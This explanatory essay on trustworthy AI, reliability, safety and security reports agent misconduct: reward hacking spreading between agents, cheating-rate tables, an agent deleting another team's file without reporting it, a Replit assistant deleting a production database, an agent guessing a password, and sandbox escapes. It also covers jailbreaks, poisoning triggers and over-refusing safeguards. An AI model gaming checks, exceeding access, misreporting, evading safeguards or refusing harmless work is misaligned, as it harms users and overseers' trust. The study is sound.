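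Developers disagree about whether to treat AI as something that can be trusted. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude describes honesty as part of the model's "ethical character". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a "Scientist AI" that would have no agency, and he also wants honesty to make it safe. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) argue in *Honesty and Its Limits* that a system without agency cannot be honest. In their view, an honest act gives someone a reason to trust, and trusting something means treating it as a person, which requires it to have agency. They think Bengio should instead aim for a reliable tool, like a calculator. They take no position on whether an AI system could ever be a person.

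Nejati-Mehr and colleagues also mention a rival theory by Simion and Kelp, who define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. On this theory, an artefact's functions give it norms, and it could be trustworthy by meeting them. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues doubt that a tool can have obligations. Even if it can, it is hard to see how a tool that dependably meets the norms of its function differs from a reliable one.

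The claim that AI cannot bear responsibility has held up better. Bryson points out that legal penalties deter people because they suffer when they lose liberty, property or status, and that nobody knows how to build an AI system that penalties would deter in the same way. She warns that corrupt owners would use AI with legal personhood as "the ultimate shell company". Others argue that when a system learns to behave in ways its makers did not expect, nobody has enough control over it to be responsible for it. Ryan replies that manufacturers already have a duty to sell safe products, and that it would be absurd for a carmaker to deny responsibility for a crash because the car had made its own decision.

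### Does the term do harm?

The claim that the term "trustworthy AI" shifts responsibility is partly empirical, and the evidence for it is indirect. The European guidelines include accountability among their seven requirements. Companies can also deflect responsibility without using the term, as Workday has done in court. Laux and colleagues cite a finding that discrimination by an algorithm provokes less outrage than discrimination by a person. This suggests that people may blame the makers less simply because a machine is involved, whether or not it is called trustworthy.

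Metzinger also complains of "ethics washing", the use of ethical debate to delay or prevent regulation. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that 26 of the expert group's 52 members came from companies or their lobbying associations. Metzinger and a colleague had drafted a list of uses that Europe should rule out, including autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens, but industry members had the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable" removed. This is good evidence that industry weakened the guidelines. It is less clear that the guidelines prevented regulation, since the AI Act later restricted social scoring. Metzinger himself considered the guidelines the best in the world on the subject.

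### Trusting the people behind the system

The expert group's guidelines acknowledge that people do not usually call machines trustworthy, but they apply the word to the people and processes around a system as well as to the technology. Ryan objects only to including the technology. He says an eBay user relies on the website and its algorithms but trusts the company to deal with fraud. Buechner and Tavani would extend trust to the whole network, including its software. Ryan answers that people still only rely on the software, however complicated the network is.

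On this view, "trustworthy AI" is shorthand for a reliable system run by trustworthy people. This reading is sensible but makes the phrase harder to apply, because several organisations can be responsible for one system. A job applicant, for example, may know something about the employer using the system but nothing about the vendor that supplied it.

Bryson would rather have accountability than trust. She wants developers to keep records of what they built and how they tested it, and to be liable for damage unless they can prove they took due care. She uses driverless cars as her model, writing that after every fatal crash up to 2018, the world knew within a week what the car had perceived and why it acted as it did. Accountability is harder to achieve with hiring tools, because a crash is obvious but a suitable applicant whom a tool rejects usually doesn't know there is anything to investigate.

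### Trust in a contract

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) defines trust in AI through a "contract", an expectation about what the model will do. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep that contract. A person trusts the model to the contract if they believe the model can keep it and accept being vulnerable if it does not. Trust requires risk, so asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task is uninformative. The contract must be explicit, and each of the European requirements could supply one.

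This makes disagreements about a system easier to state. For example, the reaction game from the previous section is trustworthy to the contract "at least 90% correct overall" but not to the contract "at least 90% correct for disabled applicants".

Jacovi and colleagues also distinguish warranted from unwarranted trust. Trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, and they propose a test in three steps:

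1. Measure how much people trust the model.
2. Change how trustworthy it really is, for example by making its predictions worse.
3. Measure their trust again.

An employer who trusts a hiring tool because of its attractive dashboard will still trust it if someone secretly replaces the model with a worse one. That trust was unwarranted from the start, even if the original model worked well.

The contractual account does not fully answer Ryan. Jacovi and colleagues restrict it to machines to which users attribute intentions, and say that trust in other automation can count as reliance. Ryan would regard attributing intentions to a machine as the mistake. Jacovi and colleagues also say that the word "contract" implies an obligation on the developer, so the party that can break a promise is still human. The account is more useful as a method, because a buyer can test whether a model meets a stated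 contract, although an applicant rarely gets to choose that contract.

### Acceptable risk in the AI Act

Laux and colleagues leave open whether machines can be trusted. They object that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act treated "trustworthy" as if it meant "of acceptable risk". The proposal banned systems with unacceptable risks, required the remaining risks of high-risk systems to be acceptable, and relied on an assessment before sale to ensure trustworthiness. The final Act kept this structure.

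Whether a risk is acceptable is a value judgement, and the proposal left it mostly to developers, who want to sell their products. The vendor of the reaction game might find it acceptable to misjudge 20 disabled applicants out of 50, and those applicants would have no say. Some systems need approval from an outside assessor, which the Act calls a notified body, but developers can choose the assessor and pay its fee. For most recruitment tools, the final Act lets vendors do the assessment themselves.

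Laux and colleagues also doubt that the Act can raise public trust. They reviewed 71 papers on trust and AI in the public sector, 33 of them empirical, and none of the empirical studies had participants from the EU. In some studies, people trusted an AI service more if they knew that a human was involved in the decision. A government could exploit this by adding a person who has little or no influence on the result. Trust in institutions correlates with acceptance of risk, but researchers do not know which causes which. If trust comes first, the Act can succeed only if people already trust the bodies that enforce it.

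*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* describes the Act more favourably, as a system that gives people proxies for trustworthiness. Few people can inspect an AI system, but they can look for the CE mark, which indicates that a product conforms to EU rules, and human regulators oversee the certification behind it. This is a reasonable division of labour, and people already depend on the same mark for toys and electrical goods. But the mark's value depends on how good the checks are, which Laux and colleagues question. They would prefer continuing checks and accountability to a single judgement before sale.

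### AlgorithmWatch's objection

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decision-making, and a group of Swiss researchers had raised related problems in early 2019, in response to the expert group's first draft. Loi asked in *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework* what "trustworthy" adds to "reliable" or "ethical", and who was supposed to trust whom. The final guidelines were clearer about whom and what people should trust, but did less to explain the advantage of "trustworthy" over asking for "lawful, ethical and robust" AI.

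Loi also asked whether a system is still the same one after an update. If people trust a model and the vendor retrains it on slightly different data, it is unclear whether their trust should carry over. The same problem affects a certificate that a vendor obtains before sale. In practice, the contractual account suggests repeating the relevant tests after each update.

The draft's emphasis on transparency raises a further difficulty, because trusting someone often means not checking what they do. Loi answers that most people will never inspect an AI system, and that their trust is well placed only if a competent and sceptical minority can inspect it for them. But experts cannot foresee every problem from the model and its training data, so Loi also wants the people affected by AI to know what can go wrong. The pymetrics case supports this, because Bommasani and colleagues found the racial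 gaps in records of the tool's actual use.

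## Reliability and safety

Philosophers who think nobody can trust a machine still accept that people rely on machines. Anyone who relies on one needs to know how often it will work and whether it will hurt anybody. Engineers call the first attribute reliability and the second safety. A system can have either without the other, though people often confuse them because many accidents begin when something breaks.

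### Four definitions

NIST takes its definitions of reliability, accuracy, robustness and safety from ISO/IEC TS 5723, an international vocabulary of trustworthiness terms published in 2022. Each definition leaves details that whoever builds or buys a system has to specify.

| Term | Meaning | What the definition leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performing as required, without failure, over a given time and in given conditions | The requirements, the time and the conditions |
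| Accuracy | Closeness of results to the true values, or to values that people accept as true | Whose values to accept when nobody knows the true ones |
| Robustness | Keeping the same level of performance when circumstances vary | Which circumstances, and how much they vary |
| Safety | Not leading, under defined conditions, to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment | The conditions, and how much danger is too much |

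A vendor can make almost any product meet the definition of reliability by narrowing the conditions. If speech recognition software always meets its requirements in a quiet room but is useless in a busy kitchen, it is reliable under the stated conditions but not robust. The phrase "under defined conditions" allows the same thing for safety. A delivery robot that is safe only on dry pavements meets the definition if its maker excludes rain, even though its buyers probably live where it rains.

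NIST explains robustness more broadly than the definition it quotes. It expects a robust system to minimise harm to people when it operates in an unexpected setting, so its concept of robustness includes some safety.

### Reliable but unsafe, safe but unreliable

A hospital's dosing system can be perfectly reliable and still poison people. If its specification has a misplaced decimal point and calls for ten times the right dose, the system will deliver exactly that dose, on time, to every patient. A train that brakes to a halt whenever any sensor reports a fault, even in a reading light, will make its passengers late most days but almost never put them in danger.

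Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, makes the best-known argument for separating reliability from safety in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She defines a failure as the inability of a component or system to perform its intended function, as set by its requirements. If a driver brakes too late to avoid the car in front, the brakes have not failed, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance. Safety is the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. A chemical plant that meets its production targets while leaking toxic gas is reliable but unsafe.

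The dosing system would have been safe if it had reliably met the right requirements, provided these included "harm nobody", but the difficulty then lies in writing them. Such requirements also would not make the train reliable. Leveson prefers to separate a system's goals from the constraints on how it may reach them. The plant's goal is to make chemicals, and not harming its neighbours is a constraint. Not running the plant would be the surest way to meet that constraint, so some compromise is almost always necessary. Constraints can also conflict with each other. For example, a train's doors must stay shut unless it has stopped at a platform, but they must open anywhere in an emergency.

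How far reliability and safety conflict depends on whether the system can stop safely. A train usually can, but an aircraft in flight can't, so its safety depends heavily on its engines continuing to run. A hiring tool can easily pass doubtful applications to a recruiter, while a driverless car on a motorway has no such easy option.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

NASA's Mars Polar Lander was probably lost because of how its parts interacted, although each worked as specified. The landing legs normally produced brief false signals when they unfolded during the descent. The software was designed to treat a signal from the legs as proof of touchdown, so it shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident. Neither more reliable legs nor software that followed its specification more closely would have prevented it.

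A system's parts can also be people. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crew member whose job was to close the doors was asleep in his cabin. The first officer had left the deck early to keep to the schedule, which was common practice. The captain could not see the doors from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light. The car deck had no dividers to contain the water. A sister ship had once made the crossing safely with its doors open, so the open doors alone do not explain the disaster. Leveson concludes that safety is a property of the whole system and that engineers must control it at that level.

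Adding a safety device can cause an accident. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes how a piece of zirconium, installed as an extra precaution in the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, broke off in 1966 and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. The sociologist Charles Perrow concluded from cases like this that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Dulac and colleagues think this is too pessimistic, because designers can make the parts less dependent. Air traffic controllers, for example, divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. Dulac and colleagues also treat the acceptable level of risk as a value judgement, as Laux and colleagues do.

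These cases show that reliable parts do not guarantee a safe system. The parts still matter, because broken components cause accidents too. A hospital, employer or carmaker that builds an AI model into a larger system therefore has to test the whole system.

A newer example is cheating that spreads through groups of AI agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and the share reached 94% when the cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Rejecting cheats helped, but 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat.

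Testing each agent alone would have missed most of this. Unlike the lander's parts, which behaved in flight as designed, the agents behaved differently because of contact with other agents. Instructions also affected their behavior. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, when they had no example to copy.

### Counting failures and harms

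Suppose two systems each attempt 1,000 tasks, and harm occurs only in tasks they do not complete.

| | Completed | Stopped or failed harmlessly | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 980 | 15 | 5 |
| System Y | 900 | 99 | 1 |

X is more reliable and Y is safer. Choosing Y means 4 fewer harms and 84 more interruptions, so Y is better if one harm is worse than 21 interruptions. One harm is clearly worse if the task is dosing insulin, but this is less clear if the worst outcome is a small refund to the wrong customer. Interruptions can also lead to harm, because people have to finish the work. If those people cause harm in more than one in 21 of the tasks they take over, Y is no longer safer. The choice is strictly a trade-off only if no available system completes 980 tasks and harms one person.

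A thousand tasks are enough to show that X completes more work, but not that Y is safer. If both systems caused harm at the same underlying rate, six harms would still split five to one or six to zero about 22% of the time. Measuring rare harms takes much longer tests. To be 95% confident that a system causes harm in fewer than one task in 1,000, a tester would need to see about 3,000 tasks in a row without harm.

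Small error rates matter more in long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, the chance rises to about 90%.

This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the agent never fixes them. An agent that caught and fixed half of its mistakes would finish about 61% of its tasks. Safety again has to be calculated separately. If one mistake in ten is harmful and the original agent stops at its first mistake, about 63% of tasks go unfinished but only about 6% end in harm.

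### When discrimination counts as harm

A hiring tool that discriminates would be hard to call unsafe on that ground under the TS 5723 definition, but easy to call unsafe under CEN's draft logging standard, prEN 18229-1. The draft defines safety as protection from harm caused by using the AI system, and it treats interference with fundamental rights as a harm. The interference may be physical, psychological, societal or economic, and it counts whether or not the victim knows about it.

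The draft is also narrower than TS 5723 in one respect. Under the draft, damage to property or the environment is a harm only when it can lead to injury or interference with rights. An AI-controlled valve that poisoned a remote lake would be unsafe under TS 5723 but not necessarily under the draft.

Widening the definition has advantages. Engineers must then look for discrimination when they analyse hazards and decide what to log, and cannot leave it to a separate ethics team. The wider definition also counts harms that victims do not know about, which makes it especially suitable for hiring.

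If "safe" covers discrimination as well as injury, a buyer who hears that a product is unsafe doesn't know whether it might injure someone or treat applicants unequally. Risk assessors have to rate a broken arm and a lost job interview on the same scale of severity. They also need legal judgement as well as engineering, because EU law allows some interference with rights when it is justified and proportionate. Discrimination may be visible only as a pattern across thousands of decisions that each look ordinary in a log. And if a change makes a product fairer but more likely to injure people, a single verdict on safety doesn't show that conflict.

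The wide definition makes sense for a law meant to protect both health and rights, as long as assessors report injuries and rights violations separately. CEN covers accuracy and robustness in a second part of the same series, which is also still a draft.

### Measuring the reliability of agents

An AI assistant from the software company Replit once deleted a production database against its instructions. A success rate averaged over many tasks does little to predict such an event. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes twelve measures in four groups. Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, and robustness is whether it copes with reworded instructions and faulty tools. Predictability is whether its confidence matches its success. Safety, in the paper's narrow sense, is how often it breaks rules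 such as "do not expose personal data" and how serious the consequences are.

Consistency of outcome was measured by running each task five times. If *p* is the share of runs that succeed, the task's score is (2*p* − 1)². Five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the measure is meant to separate reliability from ability. A buyer therefore also needs the success rate, because an agent that always fails gets a perfect consistency score but does not perform as required, which TS 5723 makes a condition of reliability.

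The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. Severity ranges from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a grave one. Rabanser and colleagues leave this score out of their overall reliability average so that good results elsewhere cannot hide rare disasters. The score itself can still hide them, because an agent that commits a grave violation in 1% of tasks gets 0.99, the same as one that commits a minor violation in 4%.

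One study tested 15 models released over about two years on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. Overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on the general tasks. Most models handled broken tools well, but many had trouble when someone reworded the instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Safety improved more clearly, with the newest models breaking far fewer rules. The most common remaining violation was a wrong charge or refund.

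The study used one agent design per benchmark and had a language model judge violations, so a different set-up could change the exact scores. The newest models it tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, covers some of those successors. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines Gray Swan's figures with others from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

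| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Someone who checked only the free space would count the task as a success. Other cheating, such as tampering with a test's scorer, may harm nobody but make the agent look more reliable than it is. The cheating rate is therefore a good reason to doubt a high completion rate, but it doesn't measure how often agents cause harm.

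The margins of error are wide. The range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the leading models is uncertain, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. An agent can also have a low average but cheat often in one scenario. If it cheated in a fifth of its runs of that scenario and never in the other 24, it would score 0.8%.

Developers can reduce cheating without making agents less useful. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), simple changes that made the test environment harder to exploit cut the cheating rate from about 6.5% to 0.8%, with no loss of task success. Safety and reliability did not conflict here, and the improvement came from changing the agents' environment, as one would expect from Leveson's argument. However, models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions, so a low cheating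 rate on easy tasks is weak evidence of a low rate on harder ones.

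## Safety and security

Reliability tests like these don't account for people trying to make the system fail. A run of 3,000 harmless tasks is good evidence only if later tasks resemble the tested ones, and an attacker looks for tasks that differ. Engineers call protection against attackers "security" and usually treat it as a separate attribute, but they disagree about where safety ends and security begins.

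### Intent and direction

Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010), in *The SEMA referential framework*, reviewed how engineers use "safety" and "security" and found that the meanings vary considerably with context. This is a problem for critical infrastructure such as power stations, where several engineering disciplines work on the same plant and a misunderstanding can leave a risk that nobody covers. The framework is named after two distinctions, System or Environment and Malicious or Accidental. Under the first, safety deals with harm that a system does to its surroundings, and security with harm that the surroundings do to the system. Under the second, safety deals with accidents and security with malice.

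| | Nobody intends the harm | Somebody intends the harm |
|---|---|---|
| The system does it | A dosing system misreads a sensor and gives too much insulin | A fraudster uses a chatbot to write scam emails |
| The system suffers it | A flood destroys the servers that run a model | A thief copies the model |

Under either distinction, the overdose is a safety problem and the theft is a security problem. Whether the flood and the scam emails are safety or security problems depends on which distinction one uses. Electrical engineers, for example, call a grid "secure" if it keeps running after a storm brings down a line, although a storm involves no malice.

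German *Sicherheit* and Chinese *anquan* each cover both safety and security, so a translator has to choose from the context. French has two words, *sûreté* and *sécurité*, which share a Latin root, *securus*, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur (2019), an engineering reference work. Their meanings depend on the field. In aviation, *sécurité* means safety and *sûreté* means security, but in nuclear power *sûreté* means safety.

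### Three hard cases

Suppose an attacker slips mislabelled scans into a tumour detector's training data, and the detector then misses tumours in real patients. This is purely a security problem if safety and security are distinguished by intent, but it is both if they are distinguished by the direction of harm, because the attacker damages the detector and the detector then harms patients. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) describes this kind of case, in which a security failure causes a safety problem.

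If a technician mislabels the same scans by mistake, the detector misses the same tumours, but the problem is one of safety rather than security because the mislabelling was unintentional. Intent also affects what testing can detect. The technician's errors are scattered, so a test on correctly labelled scans will probably reveal the damage. An attacker can make the detector fail only when a scan carries a particular small mark, and can then add that mark to any scan. If one scan in a million has the mark by chance, a test on 3,000 random scans has a 0.3% chance of including one, and a hospital that reads 1,000 scans a day would come across one about every three years.

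Misuse is a different kind of case because the system works as it should. For example, a criminal asks a model for ransomware, software that locks people's files until they pay, and the model writes it competently. This is a security problem if we classify cases by intent, and *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025), which calls for a clear boundary between accidents and attacks, would classify it that way. Classifying by the direction of harm makes it a safety problem instead, since nobody has damaged the model. The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review written for governments, also counts misuse under safety.

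If the developer has trained the model to refuse such requests, the criminal first needs a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions. A jailbreak is an attack on the system, and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI, includes enabling misuse among attackers' aims. Under the distinction by direction, the same ransomware therefore involves a security failure if the model had safeguards and only a safety failure if it had none. This result is absurd, because a developer could relieve its security team of responsibility for the problem by removing the safeguards.

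The third case is an agent that breaks into a system without being told to. A company asks an agent to collect competitors' prices, and the agent finds a price list behind a login page and guesses the password. This is a safety failure for the company on either view, unless the agent's own goal counts as malice, but an ordinary security breach for the competitor. The direction of harm therefore depends on whose system is being considered.

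The law also handles this case badly. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed prosecutors to give priority to people who use AI, including agents, to break into computers. But the main US hacking statute punishes intentional access, so it fits someone who sends an agent to break in much better than someone whose agent does so unasked.

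Developers can test for this behaviour by putting a model in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and seeing whether it gets out. Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos 5.2 model had become better at finding software flaws but less inclined to escape in controlled tests (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). So a model can get better at finding flaws without becoming more inclined to exploit them unasked, at least under test conditions.

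Intent is the better guide to methods, because random tests work against accidents but fail against people who adapt, while direction is the better guide to who needs protection. NIST's definitions do not require a choice between the two. A system is unsafe if it endangers people, whatever the cause, and insecure if outsiders can gain unauthorised access to it, so the poisoned tumour detector is both. This overlap is untidy, but it reflects how accidents and attacks combine. CEA, a French public research body, points out that an attack can set off a failure and that an ordinary design flaw can give an attacker a way in. Separate safety and security teams could miss either problem if each looked only at its own area.

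### How the rules join them

Article 15 of the AI Act combines accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in a single requirement. A high-risk system must reach an appropriate level of all three and perform consistently throughout its life. One paragraph covers errors and faults, and lists backups and fail-safe plans as possible remedies. Another covers attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter the system's behaviour, and lists data poisoning, attacks on confidentiality and adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause a model to make mistakes.

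The mislabelled scans therefore fall under the same article whether a technician or an attacker is to blame, so there is no need to settle intent. An authorised user who misuses a working system is not an outsider in this sense, but Article 9, on risk management, covers the misuse if the provider could reasonably have foreseen it. Both articles leave numerical thresholds to the standards committees.

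NIST treats "secure and resilient" as one characteristic but distinguishes the two. Resilience is the ability to recover. Security includes resilience and adds measures to avoid, resist and respond to attacks. The distinction is useful because recovery doesn't undo every harm. A hospital that restores its system from a backup ten minutes after each break-in is resilient, but the thieves still have the patients' records. NIST's wording is less helpful for accidents. If security includes all of resilience, a model that cannot recover from a flood is insecure. That defines security by direction, while the measures against attacks define it by intent.

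Under CEN's draft logging standard, prEN 18229-1, threats and vulnerabilities "are hazards only if they are themselves a source of harm" to people. If a thief copies the model behind a hiring tool, the vendor loses money, but the theft is not a hazard because nobody's health or rights suffer. If the thief copies applicants' personal data, the theft interferes with a fundamental right, so the weakness that allowed it is plausibly a hazard.

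Read strictly, the word "themselves" would exclude almost every vulnerability, including a weakness that lets an outsider change applicants' scores, because a vulnerability has no effect until someone uses it. It makes more sense to read the note as including any vulnerability that could harm people if attacked. Even then the note may exclude too much, because a thief who has copied a model can experiment on the copy in private and learn how to fool the original. NIST lists model theft as a security concern regardless of whom it harms. CEN's draft lets providers log changes in a system's security status, so a careful provider would record the theft anyway. The definition of a hazard comes from CEN's companion draft on risk management, so it will affect more than logging.

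NIST's catalogue describes attacks in more detail than any of these texts. A draft of its new edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and four co-authors, 2026), came out on 9 November. It sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life at which they happen, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on agents, which have their own index of attacks, and is taking comments until 18 December.

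The 2025 edition was about the security of "AI systems". In the new draft, the same sentences refer to "SI systems", short for "super intelligence", because of the White House's September order on terminology, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that in the industry "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond any human's. A reader could easily think the draft concerns a future technology, when it covers the chatbots and agents that companies already use. Federal agencies use both terms, sometimes on the same page, and California has told its own agencies to keep "artificial intelligence". Anyone searching for US guidance on AI security now has to try both terms.

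### Doors, patches and published flaws

An electric door lock that opens when the power fails lets people escape from a fire, but it also lets in a burglar who cuts the power. If the lock stays shut instead, it keeps the burglar out but could fatally trap people inside. Builders often avoid this choice by fitting a handle that always opens the door from the inside while the outside stays locked. Since this better design was available, the conflict between the two simple locks was not a trade-off in the strict sense. A smaller conflict remains because firefighters outside need a key.

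AI systems that stop when in doubt have a similar weakness, because people can trigger the stop deliberately. In 2023 activists in San Francisco disabled driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, exploiting the cars' sensible response to a strange object in front of the sensors. Similarly, if a hiring tool passes doubtful applications to a recruiter, someone could submit more of them than the recruiter can review.

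Safety and security can conflict over when to install a patch. Safety evidence applies to the tested version, and a security patch changes that version. Waiting for new tests is dangerous because attackers can study a published patch to find the flaw it repairs. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic's Mythos Preview model used only published Linux flaws and their patches to build working attacks in under a day each, for a few thousand dollars or less in computing.

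If a patch requires new safety tests on 3,000 tasks and a company can run 200 a day, testing takes 15 days. If the company waits for the results before patching, it leaves a known vulnerability open for that time, and attackers could have a working exploit for 14 of those days. If it patches immediately, it runs an untested system until the tests finish. A hospital may be able to disconnect the machine during testing. Designers can also separate the parts that face the internet from the parts that could hurt someone, so that patching one doesn't invalidate the safety evidence for the other.

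Separation is harder inside a model. A programmer who repairs ten lines of code knows roughly what else the repair affects, whereas retraining a model to resist a new jailbreak can change its answers on any subject. To support continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems, NIST (2026) has presented a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. If systems are updated continuously, evidence about any one version quickly goes out of date. The AI Act leaves some room for updates. Under its definition, which CEN's draft repeats, a change is a "substantial modification" only if the provider had not planned for it in the original assessment, so a provider that describes its patching process in advance may not have to repeat the assessment for each patch.

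Publishing a software flaw is also riskier than publishing the cause of an accident. Investigators publish the causes of plane crashes because the reports help airlines prevent more crashes and hardly anyone would use them to cause one. A report on a software flaw helps attackers as well as defenders, and whoever acts first has the advantage. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately and both publish the flaw once a patch is ready.

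This becomes harder when many products share the faulty code, because every maker has to be ready on the same day and a single leak exposes them all. Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, compares flaws disclosed in October 2026 with one that Dan Kaminsky found in 2008 in DNS, the internet's address system. She expects many more such cases as people use AI to search the same foundational code. The June executive order set up a voluntary clearinghouse in which US agencies and companies coordinate the search for flaws and decide which patches are most urgent. That should reduce duplicated work, but it could also create a list of unrepaired flaws that attackers would want to steal. The National Security Agency, one of the agencies involved, has conflicting interests in repairing flaws because it also uses them to spy on foreign systems.

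### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Finding a flaw to repair it takes mostly the same skills as finding one to attack. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Any difference in what a security researcher can do with the two therefore comes from the safeguards, not the model's ability.

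The June versions show how such safeguards can hinder defenders. Fable 5 passed requests on some topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, though they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average covers all users, most of whom never ask about security. Researchers who ask mostly about security had a worse experience, according to *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic* (Сизов, 2026), which relays reporting by TechCrunch. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force team complained that Fable refused even to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, said that asking for secure code could be enough to trigger the switch to the weaker model.

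The US government then restricted Fable 5 because of a jailbreak. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reported that about 100 cybersecurity leaders asked the government to reverse the decision. They argued that the ban deprived defenders of the model while the Chinese company Zhipu AI filled the gap with its own. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Fable returned on about 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the jailbreak in over 99% of cases. That is a good result against one technique, but attackers can try it again or look for others. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 63% of the time.

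*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early tests, and that Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as before. A filter can block fewer requests and still stop as many attackers. Suppose 10,000 people each send a request about security, and 100 of them are criminals. A filter that stops 95 of the criminals and 1,980 of the others blocks 2,075 requests. A better filter could block 55% fewer, about 934, by stopping the same 95 criminals but only 839 legitimate users. The 55% drop is good for defenders, but it doesn't show on its own whether the safeguards still stop as many attackers, because a filter that let more criminals through would also block fewer requests.

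Better filters reduce the conflict but do not remove it, because some requests look identical whoever sends them. Vetting users helps with those requests because it adds information about the sender that the request lacks. It works best for established organisations. A volunteer who maintains widely used free software may have trouble getting approval, and a criminal who steals an approved account gets the unrestricted model.

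### Institutes that changed their names

The UK founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

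NIST's AI Safety Institute Consortium, which started in 2024 with about 200 industry partners, became the Artificial Intelligence Consortium in May 2026. According to The National, NIST said the change reflected "newly expanded goals", including innovation and adoption, and would help carry out President Trump's AI Action Plan. The consortium has six task groups on measurement and evaluation and will continue some of its earlier work.

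Critics can read the new names as a narrowing of scope. Whether they are right about bias in the British case depends partly on how safety is defined. CEN's draft counts discrimination as a harm, so an institute that leaves it out has given up part of safety. NIST uses a narrower definition that does not include discrimination, and by that definition the British government only removed a separate subject.

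The British institute's work is broader than its new name suggests, which counts against the idea that it has stopped working on accidents. "Security" is arguably a clearer name, since much of the work concerns people who would misuse AI for weapons or crime, where the harm is intended. But the institute also studies how developers might lose control of an AI system, and in July 2025 it launched a funding programme for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. That research covers an agent that breaks in without being asked, even if nobody meant any harm.

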